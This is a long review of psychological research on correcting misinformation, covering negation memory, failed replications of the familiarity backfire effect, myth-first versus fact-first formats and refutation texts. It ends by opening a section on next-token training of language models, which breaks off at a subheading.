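*"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) found that people do not always store a negation separately from the claim it negates. The paper compared two accounts of how people understand the sentence "Tom is not guilty". In the schema-plus-tag model, a person thinks of Tom as guilty and attaches a "not", which they can later forget. In the fusion model, the person converts the whole sentence into "Tom is innocent", so there is no separate "not" to forget.

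In their first experiment, students read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and judged whether a behaviour fitted the description. After a negated description like this one, they responded faster to tidy behaviour, such as folding clothes neatly, than to untidy behaviour, even when they answered correctly. The words "not tidy" had apparently made them think of tidiness.

The second experiment, with 224 students, separated traits that have a ready opposite from traits that do not. Most people asked for the opposite of "warm" immediately say "cold", but have no such word for "responsible" or "romantic". For traits with a ready opposite, students were now faster with behaviours that matched the intended meaning, as the fusion model predicts. For the other traits, they showed the earlier pattern again.

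After a five-minute word task, the students had to write down the original descriptions. They lost the "not" in 38 percent of negations without a ready opposite, remembering "not responsible" as "responsible", for example, and in 14 percent of negations with one. In another 13 percent of negations with a ready opposite, they wrote the opposite instead, remembering "not warm" as "cold", which kept the meaning.

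These findings also complicate Gilbert's theory. If a reader understands "not warm" directly as "cold", the reader may never have accepted "warm". Mayo and colleagues leave open how initial acceptance would work for such negations.

They also give a reason to expect that people may misremember many refutations. A denial that a particular event happened is usually hard to restate without a negation, and so is "vaccines do not cause autism". A reader who forgets the "not" is left with the myth. The brain myth is easier to refute because "people use all of their brain" contains no negation to forget.

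These experiments still differ greatly from debunking a myth. The students read brief descriptions of fictional people, about whom they had no prior beliefs, and were tested within minutes. The descriptions were in Hebrew, which Mayo and colleagues describe as having no equivalent of prefixes such as "un-". This may make Hebrew speakers more likely to store "not" as a separate tag.

A ready opposite helped less when the denial was outside the sentence. Some students saw a red background, instead of the word "not", when a description was false. This is closer to the separate "true" and "false" labels that Skurnik and colleagues used. Students lost the word "not" in 45 percent of cases when the trait had no ready opposite and in 10 percent when it had one. For the red background, the figures were 30 and 19 percent.

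### The advice not to repeat the myth

In 2007, Schwarz and colleagues concluded from the flyer experiment that it is usually safer to leave the myth out and make the facts familiar. They wrote that a correction can work if the myth reliably reminds people of the fact, but that this is difficult to achieve.

The *Debunking Handbook*, a free guide for communicators by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, gave similar advice in 2011. *The Debunking Handbook Part 2* described the flyer experiment and concluded that the backfire effect was real. It said communicators should ideally "avoid mentioning the myth altogether while correcting it". If they had to mention it, they should put the main fact in the headline, not the myth in large, bold letters. Lewandowsky later gave the example that "vaccinations save many lives" would be better than "it's a myth that vaccines cause autism".

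The handbook made the evidence look firmer than it was. It cited the 2005 paper on health warnings for the flyer experiment, but that paper does not include the experiment. A reader would reasonably have assumed that the flyer result had appeared in a scientific journal.

The comparison between the two flyers was the only evidence available in 2011 that directly tested leaving the myths out. It measured young adults' intentions half an hour later and could not show how people who already believed a particular myth would respond. A parent worried about autism, for example, would learn nothing about it from reading that vaccinations save many lives.

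The advice nevertheless lasted. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) warned that repeating false information to correct it makes people more likely to believe it later, and recommended making the truth as easy to process as possible. In 2017, Lewandowsky thought it premature to call the handbook wrong, even though his own experiments with colleagues had not found a familiarity backfire effect. He argued that the effect might still appear when people pay too little attention to properly remember that a claim was labelled false, for instance when they hear a correction on the radio while driving.

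## Attempts to replicate the familiarity backfire effect

If people forget a denial sooner than the claim it denies, a correction should be most likely to backfire when readers are old or distracted, the delay before testing is long, the correction is brief, or the claim is new to them. From 2017 on, psychologists tested all of these conditions, mostly with larger samples than the early experiments. Their corrections usually lowered belief or left it unchanged. A few raised it, but those increases did not recur reliably when researchers repeated the experiment or measured belief in another way.

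### Familiar myths, older readers and long delays

In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) tested 93 students aged 16 to 28 and 109 adults aged 50 to 87 on myths such as the claim that ostriches hide their heads in the sand. The myths covered many subjects, so a strong reaction to a contentious one, such as vaccination, could not determine the results.

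Participants rated 20 common myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10, and learned after each rating whether the statement was true. Some explanations were brief and gave no reasons, but repeated the statement twice. Others added three or four sentences of detail. Participants rated the statements again immediately, after half an hour or after a week, and some of the older adults waited three weeks.

Average belief in the myths started at about 6 in both age groups. After the corrections it was lower at every delay, even for older adults who had read only brief corrections. Among the students, belief ended higher than it started for only one of the 20 myths, that cancer screening is greatly beneficial. It rose from 5.04 to 5.33 a week after a brief correction. That figure probably comes from only about 15 people, so a small rise in one myth out of 20 is not surprising.

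The experiment had no uncorrected group, but this is unlikely to have hidden a backfire effect. Rating a myth makes it more familiar, so belief would probably have risen slightly without a correction. Belief did rise slightly in an uncorrected group that Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested later.

Familiarity still seemed to matter. Belief in the facts held steady for a week, but belief in the myths crept back up between half an hour and a week after the correction. A fact's familiarity and people's memory of the explanation both favour judging it true, whereas for a corrected myth the two conflict. Lewandowsky argued on Shaping Tomorrow's World that if the data contain signs of this process, researchers should conclude that the backfire effect does not always occur, rather than that it does not exist. That is reasonable, but familiarity could make corrections less effective without ever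 making them harmful, and only harm would justify leaving a myth uncorrected.

### The vaccine experiments again

Ecker and colleagues describe an even earlier retest of the flu vaccine flyer, which set myths against facts. In this 2013 study, Cameron and colleagues compared the flyer with other ways of correcting flu vaccine myths, questioning participants beforehand and again a week later. Every version reduced misconceptions, the flyer with the myths most and the materials that gave only facts least. These results concern knowledge and belief, however, whereas the apparent backfire in the original experiment was in people's intentions to get vaccinated.

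In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the experiment by Pluviano and colleagues, in which a booklet of myths and facts seemed to increase belief that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 380 adults in the UK to five groups. Four saw the original experiment's materials. The fifth saw the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, without the facts. If familiarity causes backfire, this group should have done worst.

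The researchers asked seven questions about each outcome, whereas the original analysis had used one. They asked participants one question per outcome at the start, then the seven questions immediately after the materials and again a week later.

No group scored significantly higher than the control group, either immediately or a week later. The booklet immediately lowered concern about side effects and belief in the autism link, but after a week neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The labelled myths alone had no significant effect.

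That last group leaves a little room for doubt, because after a week 16 percent of its members had stronger misconceptions than at the start, compared with 10 percent of the control group. But these percentages represent only 13 and 7 people, and immediately after reading, the figure was 20 percent in both groups.

Pluviano and colleagues reported another backfire effect in 2019, among 60 parents. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson therefore separately analysed participants with young children and the third of the sample most concerned about vaccines. They also reanalysed the data using only the original single questions. None of these analyses showed a backfire effect. Ecker and colleagues had planned the sample to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small effect, but they should have detected one as large as the original.

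It is unclear why the original experiment came out differently. Its participants lived in Italy and the UK when vaccine hesitancy was relatively high there, so some may have had a worldview backfire effect, in which people defend a belief that matters to them and end up holding it more strongly. This effect does not depend on familiarity, so it could occur even if the correction never repeated the myth. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that the evidence for it comes only from subgroups of participants, which vary from study to study, and that many later experiments failed to find it.

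### Claims that readers had never heard

Most people already know the myths used in these experiments, but a correction should be most likely to backfire when the reader has never heard the claim.

Ecker and colleagues tested this with six false and six true claims that a separate group had found unfamiliar, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. The claims looked like social media posts, and each correction repeated the false claim beside the word "FALSE" and a red cross. Corrections gave no reasons, because reasons would have made them easier to remember and a backfire less likely. A week later, participants answered indirect questions, which did not state the claims, and then rated the claims directly. A control group saw neither claims nor corrections before the test.

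The table gives average scores for the false claims after a week, on scales from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more belief.

| Experiment | Indirect questions: control | Indirect questions: correction only | Direct ratings: control | Direct ratings: correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Second | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| Third, easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
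| Third, hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The first experiment, with 371 participants across all conditions, found a backfire effect on the indirect questions. People who had seen only the correction scored 0.34 points higher than the control group, a statistically significant difference, and slightly higher than the 5.31 average of people who had seen the false claim without a correction. But the correction-only group's direct ratings were almost identical to the control group's. Ecker and colleagues calculated that the indirect answers were only 2.8 times as likely if the correction had an effect as if it had none, which they considered weak evidence.

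The backfire did not recur in the second experiment, which used the same materials and delay with 939 participants. The third experiment, with 408 participants, tested Lewandowsky's suggestion that distraction might produce a backfire. Participants had to remember a pattern of dots while reading each correction. Those with an easy pattern believed the false claims less than the control group did. Those with a hard pattern did not differ significantly from the control group, so distraction removed the benefit of the correction but did not produce a backfire.

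Across the three experiments, the indirect answers were about nine times as likely if corrections had no effect as they were if corrections had an effect. The direct ratings were inconclusive but leaned towards corrections lowering belief.

These comparisons are not perfectly controlled. The researchers recruited the control groups separately and tested them only once, while 16 to 32 percent of the delayed groups did not return. Those who returned may have been more careful than average. This could have raised or lowered the scores, which makes a difference as small as 0.34 points harder to interpret.

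### Denials that come out of nowhere

A "FALSE" label makes it obvious that somebody has made the claim, but a denial in ordinary prose may not. If a story mentions that a car was not blue when nobody has suggested that it was, readers have to work out why the writer brought up the colour. Autry and Duarte argued in 2021 that this extra thought could make the false detail more familiar than a labelled correction would.

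In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) found in their first experiment that people who read a denial without the original claim relied on the false detail more than people whose story contained neither. But this experiment used a single story, and the effect was not statistically significant in a second experiment with more varied materials.

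Prike and colleagues suggest that the effect may have occurred because the denials were odd, not because of familiarity. One story said that a table turned out not to be square, although no table had been mentioned before. A reader could reasonably suspect that the writer had a reason to mention squareness.

They wrote news stories in which the denial was less strange and concerned the cause of an event. In one, a Japanese football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says that a failed drug test was not the reason. The control version mentions no cause. In their first experiment, 276 people answered open questions about the stories, and scorers counted answers that relied on the false cause. People who had read only the denial did not rely on the false cause significantly more than the control group did. But the estimate was in the direction of a backfire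 effect, and reliance on the false cause rose in two of the four stories, the one about the footballer and one about a local government's budget deficit.

For the second experiment, with 604 people, the researchers replaced those two stories because they thought readers had distrusted the denials. They also switched to rating scales. Immediately after reading, people who had seen only a denial relied on the false cause 0.48 standard deviations less than the control group did. A week later the difference was 0.04, and the data were about 12 times as likely if the denial had no effect as if it had one. Replacing the two stories had made a backfire less likely, so this experiment could not settle whether distrust causes one.

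The third experiment brought back the two stories whose denials a separate group had distrusted, along with two whose denials the group had found fairly trustworthy. Another 276 people read all four stories, one of each kind with its denial and one without, for comparison. Nobody saw the original claims.

The trusted denials lowered reliance on the false cause by 0.47 standard deviations on the rating scales and made no significant difference to the open answers. The distrusted denials significantly increased reliance on the false cause in the open answers but made no significant difference on the rating scales. One participant noted that officials had denied that a sports arena caused the budget deficit and concluded that "it is probably due to the sports arena".

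Open answers can exaggerate a backfire. Someone who has read nothing about drugs is unlikely to mention them when explaining a footballer's absence, so the control group's score is close to zero and a denial can hardly lower it. The rating questions avoid this problem because everyone sees the false cause in them. But open answers are closer to ordinary life, where nobody gives people a list of causes to rate.

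The increase also depends on only two stories. These differed from the trusted ones in ways other than the credibility of the denial, so distrust may not be the whole explanation. If distrust was responsible, the result is a backfire but not a familiarity backfire, and it may not be a mistake. A person who knows only that an official has denied something embarrassing may be right to become more suspicious.

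### How noisy ratings can look like backfire

Regression to the mean can look like backfire even when a correction lowers everyone's belief. Suppose 90 people all believe a myth at a level of 5 out of 10, and a correction lowers this to 4 for every one of them. Each time they rate the myth, a third answer 2 points too low, a third answer accurately and a third answer 2 points too high, regardless of what they answered before. Before the correction, 30 people therefore give each of the ratings 3, 5 and 7. Afterwards, each of these groups splits evenly among 2, 4 and 6, so the average rating in the group that first answered 3 rises to 4.

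| First rating | People | Average second rating, corrected | Average second rating, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 30 | 4 | 5 |

The average rating of the 30 people who began at 3 rose to 4 because of regression to the mean, since their first ratings were low by chance. A researcher who looked only at this group might wrongly conclude that the correction had backfired and made sceptics more convinced.

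The error becomes clear from a comparison with the uncorrected group. Without a correction, the people who began at 3 would have risen to 5, so their ratings ended a point lower with the correction than without it. Only 10 of the 90 corrected people raised their rating by at least 2 points, compared with 30 of the 90 uncorrected people. More reliable answers would also solve the problem, because if ratings were off by only a quarter of a point, every corrected person's second rating would be lower than the first.

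Swire-Thompson and colleagues found something similar in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. For each of 21 false claims, they calculated a "backfire rate", the percentage of people whose belief rose by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the three weeks after a correction. The rate averaged 12.65 percent in the first experiment, while 24.03 percent of uncorrected people showed the same rise. Such rises were also more common without a correction in the second experiment, and no claim had a significantly higher rate among corrected people in either experiment.

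Rates for individual claims ranged from about 5 to 32 percent in the first experiment, and were generally higher for claims that people rated less reliably. The researchers measured each claim's reliability by correlating the first and second ratings from people who saw no correction.

The result closest to a backfire involved the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. In the second experiment, Americans who had read a correction three weeks earlier believed this more than uncorrected people had when they first saw the claim. The difference was significant on its own but not after the researchers adjusted for testing 21 claims. With that many tests, one such result is likely by chance.

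The researchers chose the Marmite claim to be unfamiliar to Americans. As the familiarity explanation predicts, less familiar claims had higher backfire rates in the second experiment, with a weaker trend in the first. But people also rated unfamiliar claims less consistently, which makes it hard to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of unreliable ratings. After the researchers accounted for reliability, unfamiliarity explained no additional variation in backfire rates in the first experiment and about an additional 7 percent in the second.

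Low reliability may also mean that people have no settled opinion about an obscure claim, not that they answered carelessly. The link with reliability therefore doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity. The stronger evidence against a backfire is that belief rose more often among people who received no correction than among people who did.

Unreliable measures could still explain many of the earlier reports. In a previous review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and her co-authors found that every reported familiarity backfire effect was measured with a single question. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the influence of any one careless or uncertain answer.

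### Corrections wear off

Corrections that do not backfire can still wear off. In the second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, people who had just read a correction scored 3.65 on the indirect questions, far below the control group's 5.01. A week later the average was 4.99, so almost all the benefit had gone. The denials that Prike and colleagues tested also lost nearly all their effect within a week among people who had not seen the original claim.

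The correction had a more lasting benefit for people who had already seen the claim. In the same experiment by Ecker and colleagues, people who had seen a false claim and then its correction scored 4.98 after a week, while those who had seen only the claim scored 5.51.

Explanations seem to help as well. Swire-Thompson and colleagues used corrections that included two or three sentences of explanation and referred to a reputable source. Three weeks later, belief in the false claims among people who had read the corrections was still more than one standard deviation below what it had been at first among uncorrected people. The claims and participants differed from those in the other experiments, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference in results. But Swire and colleagues compared brief and detailed corrections within the same experiments and found that the detailed ones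 lasted better. For people aged 65 and over, however, detailed corrections of myths worked no better than brief ones.

Forgetting the correction is probably a large part of why belief returns over time. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that measured belief and memory for corrections immediately and after a month. Belief returned further towards its original level in people who remembered fewer of the corrections, but it never rose above that level. People with poor memories may differ in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that forgetting caused belief to return.

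Forgetting alone cannot easily explain why corrections fade faster than confirmations. Ecker and colleagues also told people that certain unfamiliar claims were true. Direct ratings of these claims averaged 5.56 immediately and 5.71 a week later, compared with 3.77 among people who had never seen them. The effect of confirmation did weaken on the indirect questions, so people had apparently forgotten something. But when they saw the claim itself again, its familiarity would still have favoured the right answer. Ecker and colleagues suggest that after a week, the familiarity a correction gives to a false claim may roughly cancel out what people still remember of the correction.

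Swire and colleagues therefore recommend repeating important corrections, even though each repetition also makes the myth more familiar. Ecker and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which several retractions reduced people's reliance on misinformation more than a single retraction did. This contrasts with what Skurnik and colleagues had found among older adults after three days.

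## How a correction is written: myth first, fact first and refutation texts

Detailed corrections tend to outlast brief ones. Besides choosing how much detail to include, the writer must decide whether to mention the myth and, if so, where to put it. The table shows the brain myth corrected in the main formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | People use only 10 percent of their brains. FALSE. |
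| Fact alone | People use all of their brain. Scans show activity throughout it, and damage to almost any part impairs some ability. |
| Myth, then fact | People use only 10 percent of their brains. This is a myth. Scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part impairs some ability. |
| Fact, then myth | Scans show activity throughout the brain, and damage to almost any part impairs some ability. It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains. |
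| Fact, myth, fact | People use all of their brain. A common myth puts the figure at 10 percent. The myth confuses untapped ability with idle tissue. Scans show activity throughout the brain. |

Psychologists have had reasons to favour each of the longer formats. Giving the fact alone avoids making the myth more familiar. Putting the fact after the myth means readers see it last, and people often remember the most recent information best. Putting the fact first tells readers what is wrong with the myth before they see it, and people also tend to remember what comes first. The last format puts the fact both before and after the myth. A well-known experiment about a fire suggests that the bare label has little in its favour except brevity.

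### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, studied the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from misinformation after a correction. They used a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, adapted from earlier work by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. An early report said a closet contained carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one said this was wrong and the closet was empty.

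In one experiment, 81 students read the reports, wrote down what they remembered and did another task for ten minutes. They then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted how many answers were consistent with the paint and gas explanation and how many with arson.

| What the reports said | Paint-and-gas answers | Arson answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 |
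| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone made almost no difference. Forgetting cannot explain this, because 95 percent of the students who read only the denial remembered it. Students who also read about evidence of arson, gasoline-soaked rags, relied on the paint and gas much less, even though only 75 percent of them remembered the correction.

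Johnson and Seifert's explanation is that people try to build a connected account of what happened. The paint and gas explain the explosions and the toxic fumes. A denial removes that explanation without supplying another, so readers who need a cause go back to the old one. Mentioning arson gives them a different cause.

A separate experiment with 61 students tested whether the paint and gas came to mind simply because the reports had mentioned them. Some students read that the closet was empty from the start and that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. They gave only 1.13 paint-and-gas answers on average, although 80 percent could remember what the shop sold. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave 3.88 such answers without a correction and 3.40 with one. A claim that students merely remembered therefore influenced their answers much less than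 one that explained an event.

Some of the misinformation persisted despite the alternative explanation. Students who read about the arson still mentioned the paint and gas 3.25 times on average without noting that neither was there, nearly as often as those who read only the denial (3.71). The experiment had no group that read about both the paint and the arson but never saw a denial, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the alternative alone.

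Denying the myth that people use only 10% of their brain can leave a gap, much as retracting the explanation for an event does, because the reader still doesn't know the right figure. The sentence "People use all of their brain" gives that figure.

In an earlier experiment that Lewandowsky describes on Shaping Tomorrow's World, he and his colleagues found that warning people in advance about the continued influence effect reduced their reliance on misinformation as much as filling the gap with a factual alternative did. This suggests that people sometimes have the correction in memory but don't retrieve it unless something prompts them to. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, allows for this explanation and also for the possibility that people may fail to work the correct information into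 their understanding.

The fire experiment also shows why researchers can disagree about whether a correction worked. Readers who learned of the arson gave 1.72 fewer paint-and-gas answers than uncorrected readers, but half an answer more than people who had never heard of the paint and gas. The first difference measures how much the correction helped, and the second measures how much misinformation persisted. Critics of a meta-analysis of corrections of science misinformation disputed how it had handled these two quantities. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) answered that the meta-analysis had kept the two separate in its data and had mainly used the first.

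### Reminding readers of the myth

A writer can supply the correct explanation without repeating the false one. *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes a 2017 experiment in which Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky tested whether leaving out the false claim is wise. Sixty undergraduates read pairs of news stories, and in half of the pairs the second story corrected a claim from the first. Some corrections stated only the new claim, some hinted that it replaced an earlier one, and some repeated the earlier claim beside the new one.

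A newspaper that first gave an earthquake's magnitude as 7.2 and later learned that it was 6.8 could report "a magnitude of 6.8", "a revised magnitude of 6.8" or "a magnitude of 6.8, not 7.2 as first reported". Students relied on the old claim most after corrections that gave only the new information, like the first, and least after corrections that repeated the old claim, like the last. Flynn and Li, in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, a summary for public relations professionals, add that all three kinds helped somewhat.

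One likely reason is that a reader who sees only the new claim, "6.8", may not notice that it corrects anything. But the students answered questions within minutes, while the reminder was still fresh. The experiment could not show whether the explicit reminder would still work best after a week, when the familiarity explanation predicts it would cause problems.

Later experiments also found benefits from reminders. *Reminders of Everyday Misinformation Statements Can Enhance Memory* ran two experiments with 96 people each, using statements from news websites, and showed a reminder of the misinformation before only some of the corrections. The reminders could improve memory for the corrections and belief in them, at least in the short term. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tracked readers' eye movements and found that an explicit reminder reduced the misinformation's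 continued influence in new fictional news stories. The reminder also helped people recall the original cause, the alternative cause and the retraction. The better memory for the retraction suggests that reminders do more than make the misinformation familiar.

Not everyone agrees that corrections should restate the myth. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* found that people who hear misinformation repeatedly are more likely to report it than people who hear it once, however many sources repeat it. The paper suggests that corrections should perhaps avoid restating the claim. It proposes that timing could explain the conflicting results, since the experiments where restating helped gave the correction some time after the misinformation. Timing may matter, but it can't fully explain the conflict, because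 experiments on the order of myth and fact presented the two with no delay between them, and people still believed the myth less than they would have without a correction.

### Does the order matter?

The main comparison of myth-first and fact-first corrections is *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021), which includes four experiments with different subjects and delays.

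In the first, 588 Americans read an article in which some scientists denied that humans cause global warming. They then read a correction of about 560 words that put the myth first, put the fact first or gave only the facts, and answered questions immediately afterwards. Their average scores for accurate climate beliefs were 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50 respectively on a five-point scale, too close to distinguish.

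The formats did produce different answers to one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97 percent. People who read the myth first answered 77 percent on average, compared with 89 percent for those who read the fact first and 88 percent for those who read only facts. This favours starting with the fact, but it was a single question, and a third measure, people's estimates of the human contribution to warming, showed no significant difference.

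The second experiment took place in an online course about climate science denial, where 1,002 students completed surveys in the first and sixth weeks. For each of four lectures between the surveys, some students saw the myth first and others saw the fact first. Students' knowledge scores rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and the order made no difference. But the scores were so high at the start that neither order could have raised them much.

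The other two experiments used corrections of about 65 words on the brain, alcohol, animals, hypnotism and flu. Each person read corrections on four of these subjects, each in a different format, and no correction on the fifth, which served as the control. For the myth that alcohol promotes sleep, the myth-first version stated the claim, called it a myth and explained that alcohol disrupts sleep later in the night. The fact-first version gave the same explanation and ended by calling the claim a myth. The facts-only version opened by stating that alcohol adversely affects sleep.

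When 99 people rated the claims immediately, every format lowered belief in the myths compared with no correction. The formats did not differ significantly, but the evidence that they were equally effective was weak.

The last experiment tested 197 students after one week or three weeks. All the formats still worked better than the control, and myth first now worked better than fact first, both on direct ratings (p = 0.007) and on indirect questions (p = 0.008). The facts-only version did about as well as myth first. If mentioning the myth had done harm by making it more familiar, the facts-only version should have done better than the others as memory of the explanations faded.

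These differences were much smaller than the effect of having any correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured them with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with the format after setting aside other known sources of variation. It was at most 0.02 when they compared only the correction formats and 0.28 when they included the control.

The advantage of myth-first corrections after a delay could come from ending on the fact, or from readers having the myth in mind while they read the explanation. Swire-Thompson and colleagues could not tell which. A version that stated the fact at both the start and the end would have helped to separate the two possibilities, but they did not include one.

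Their facts-only result also gives less support to avoiding the myth than it may seem to, because "alcohol adversely affects sleep" directly contradicts "alcohol promotes sleep", and the explanation conceded that alcohol may help people fall asleep. A fact can replace a myth without naming it only if it answers the same question. Lewandowsky's example of a message without the myth, that vaccinations save many lives, does not address whether vaccines cause autism.

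In the final experiment, students who read three refuted myths about a subject and no true statements later believed true statements about that subject less than they believed true statements about a subject they had read nothing about. They may have inferred that most claims about the subject were false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect that this came partly from the test, which asked about a closed set of closely related claims, but the result is still a reason to include some facts in a list of myths.

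### Refutation texts in education

Teachers faced the same choice long before fact-checkers did, because pupils arrive with wrong ideas about science. Education researchers use the term "refutation text" for a passage that states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. The term is narrower than "refutation", which can also mean just the word "false". *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example which says that many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, that this is not true, and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

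Their meta-analysis combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 people. It included only studies in which the comparison group received the same general information without the refutation, which makes them a fairly direct test of whether mentioning the misconception helps or hurts. Mentioning it helped by 0.41 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.51), and only five of the 44 comparisons favoured the text without the refutation.

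The benefit did not depend on the refutation text being longer, since it was 0.45 when the two texts differed in length by less than 10 percent. It also did not shrink with time. The average was 0.39 in tests on the same day, 0.38 after two days to a week, and 0.43 after eight days to a month. Two comparisons with longer delays averaged 0.56. These figures come from different studies with different materials, so they don't show how one group's knowledge changed. They also measure the difference between readers of the two texts, which can stay the same while both groups forget.

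Part of the average effect may reflect selective publication. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the effect fell to 0.28. They considered publication bias a minor concern, but the effect was 0.45 in journal articles and only 0.11 in dissertations, which students write up whether or not the results are exciting. The dissertation estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six comparisons.

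Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, searched more widely and found 76 studies with 10,265 people, including 18 unpublished reports. Refutation texts raised accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other texts, and results did not differ significantly between published and unpublished work. Refutation texts also lowered inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.55). That result comes from only ten studies, but it bears most directly on the worry that refutations spread myths. If restating a misconception made it more believable, readers of refutation texts should have held it more strongly than readers of texts that left it out.

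The effect varies widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues calculated that the true effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.53 (a moderate disadvantage) to 1.26 (a very large benefit). They examined 26 features of the texts, readers and studies and found none that explained the differences. Refutation texts usually help, but nobody can yet reliably predict when one will fail. The texts had no significant effect on readers' attitudes or emotions.

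In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students learned from refutation texts, but no more than others learned from standard texts that also gave and explained the answer. Such readers may get most of the benefit from a good explanation alone. The result could also depend on the kind of test. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who read refutation texts wrote better explanations afterwards than people who read ordinary texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions.

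### Having the myth and the correction in mind together

The usual explanation of how refutation texts work is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which the psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien proposed. It assumes that nothing in long-term memory ever disappears, so a correction cannot erase the brain myth and has to compete with it.

According to the framework, when a reader sees the words "people use only 10 percent of their brains", the old belief comes to mind automatically. The reader then reads in the next sentence that scans show activity throughout the brain. Because the old belief is still active, the reader holds both ideas in mind at once, which researchers call co-activation, and can notice that they conflict. The reader then stores the new information in connection with the old, so both come to mind the next time someone mentions the 10 percent figure.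 A well-explained fact has more connections and so tends to prevail.

Someone reading a plain text about brain scans might learn that the whole brain is active and still believe the myth, without noticing that the two are incompatible. The framework thus reverses the worry about familiarity, because bringing the myth to mind lets the correction attach to it. Refutation texts are meant to make the myth reliably remind readers of the fact, which Schwarz and colleagues had thought difficult.

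*Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* gives a related account, in which the conflict mainly makes the correction more memorable. It adds that recalling the misinformation can help or hurt, depending on whether people recollect the earlier episode or merely find the claim familiar.

The evidence fits co-activation but does not establish it. Explicit reminders and refutation texts both work better on average than corrections that omit the myth, as the theory predicts. But the theory does not clearly explain why putting the myth first should work better than putting the fact first in a 65-word correction, where readers have both ideas in mind either way. A simpler explanation is that myth-first corrections end on the fact. Older theories of conceptual change explain the effect of refutation texts differently. They hold that people give up an idea only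 when they become dissatisfied with it, and a refutation gives them a reason to be.

### The 2020 handbook and later findings

The 2011 *Debunking Handbook* advised communicators to avoid mentioning the myth if they could. Skeptical Science's 2020 edition, by 22 researchers, advises them to state it once, immediately before correcting it. It recommends starting with the fact, then giving a warning that a myth is coming, the myth, an explanation of how it misleads, and the fact again.

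The handbook applies this to the claim that modern climate change must be natural because the climate has always changed naturally. The example opens with the evidence that humans are causing global warming, then states the myth and names the error of assuming that what caused something in the past must always be the cause. It compares this to deciding that a murder victim died naturally because other people have died naturally. The example leads with the fact only because the fact is clear and memorable. If the truth is too complicated to state briefly, the handbook suggests first explaining why the myth is wrong.

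Later research supports mentioning the myth. Danielson and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence, because their comparison texts were not refutations and their studies covered many scientific subjects. The evidence also supports the warning against relying on a simple "this is not true". The warehouse experiment is one example, and in their 2026 meta-analysis Ye and colleagues could not establish that labels remove the whole effect of repetition.

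The case for leading with the fact is weaker. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that it worked better on one question about scientific agreement, and they suggest that the 97 percent figure may be the sort of memorable fact the handbook describes. At their longest delays, putting the myth first worked better. Neither result is strong evidence against the handbook's format, which both starts and ends with the fact.

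At least one of the handbook's recommendations, explaining why people thought the misinformation was correct in the first place, was not supported in two experiments. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) told some readers that a false report came from deliberate deception or an honest mistake. These corrections worked no better than ones that only identified the report as false. This does not undermine the rest of the format, because explaining where a claim came from is different from explaining the flaw in its reasoning.

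The handbook still advises against repeating a myth more than necessary, because of the illusory truth effect. It also advises against correcting myths that hardly anyone has heard, such as the claim that earwax can dissolve concrete. Correcting an obscure claim publicizes it and lets whoever invented it choose the subject, and the time would usually be better spent on a myth that people already believe. Fear of a backfire is no longer the main reason for this advice, since the handbook accepts that a correction does little damage even when it introduces a new myth.

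## What next-token training does with a myth inside a refutation

The order and wording of a correction usually make only a small difference to human readers. They may matter more for a language model in training, because they determine which words the model has to predict and what text comes before them.

### One refutation, word by word

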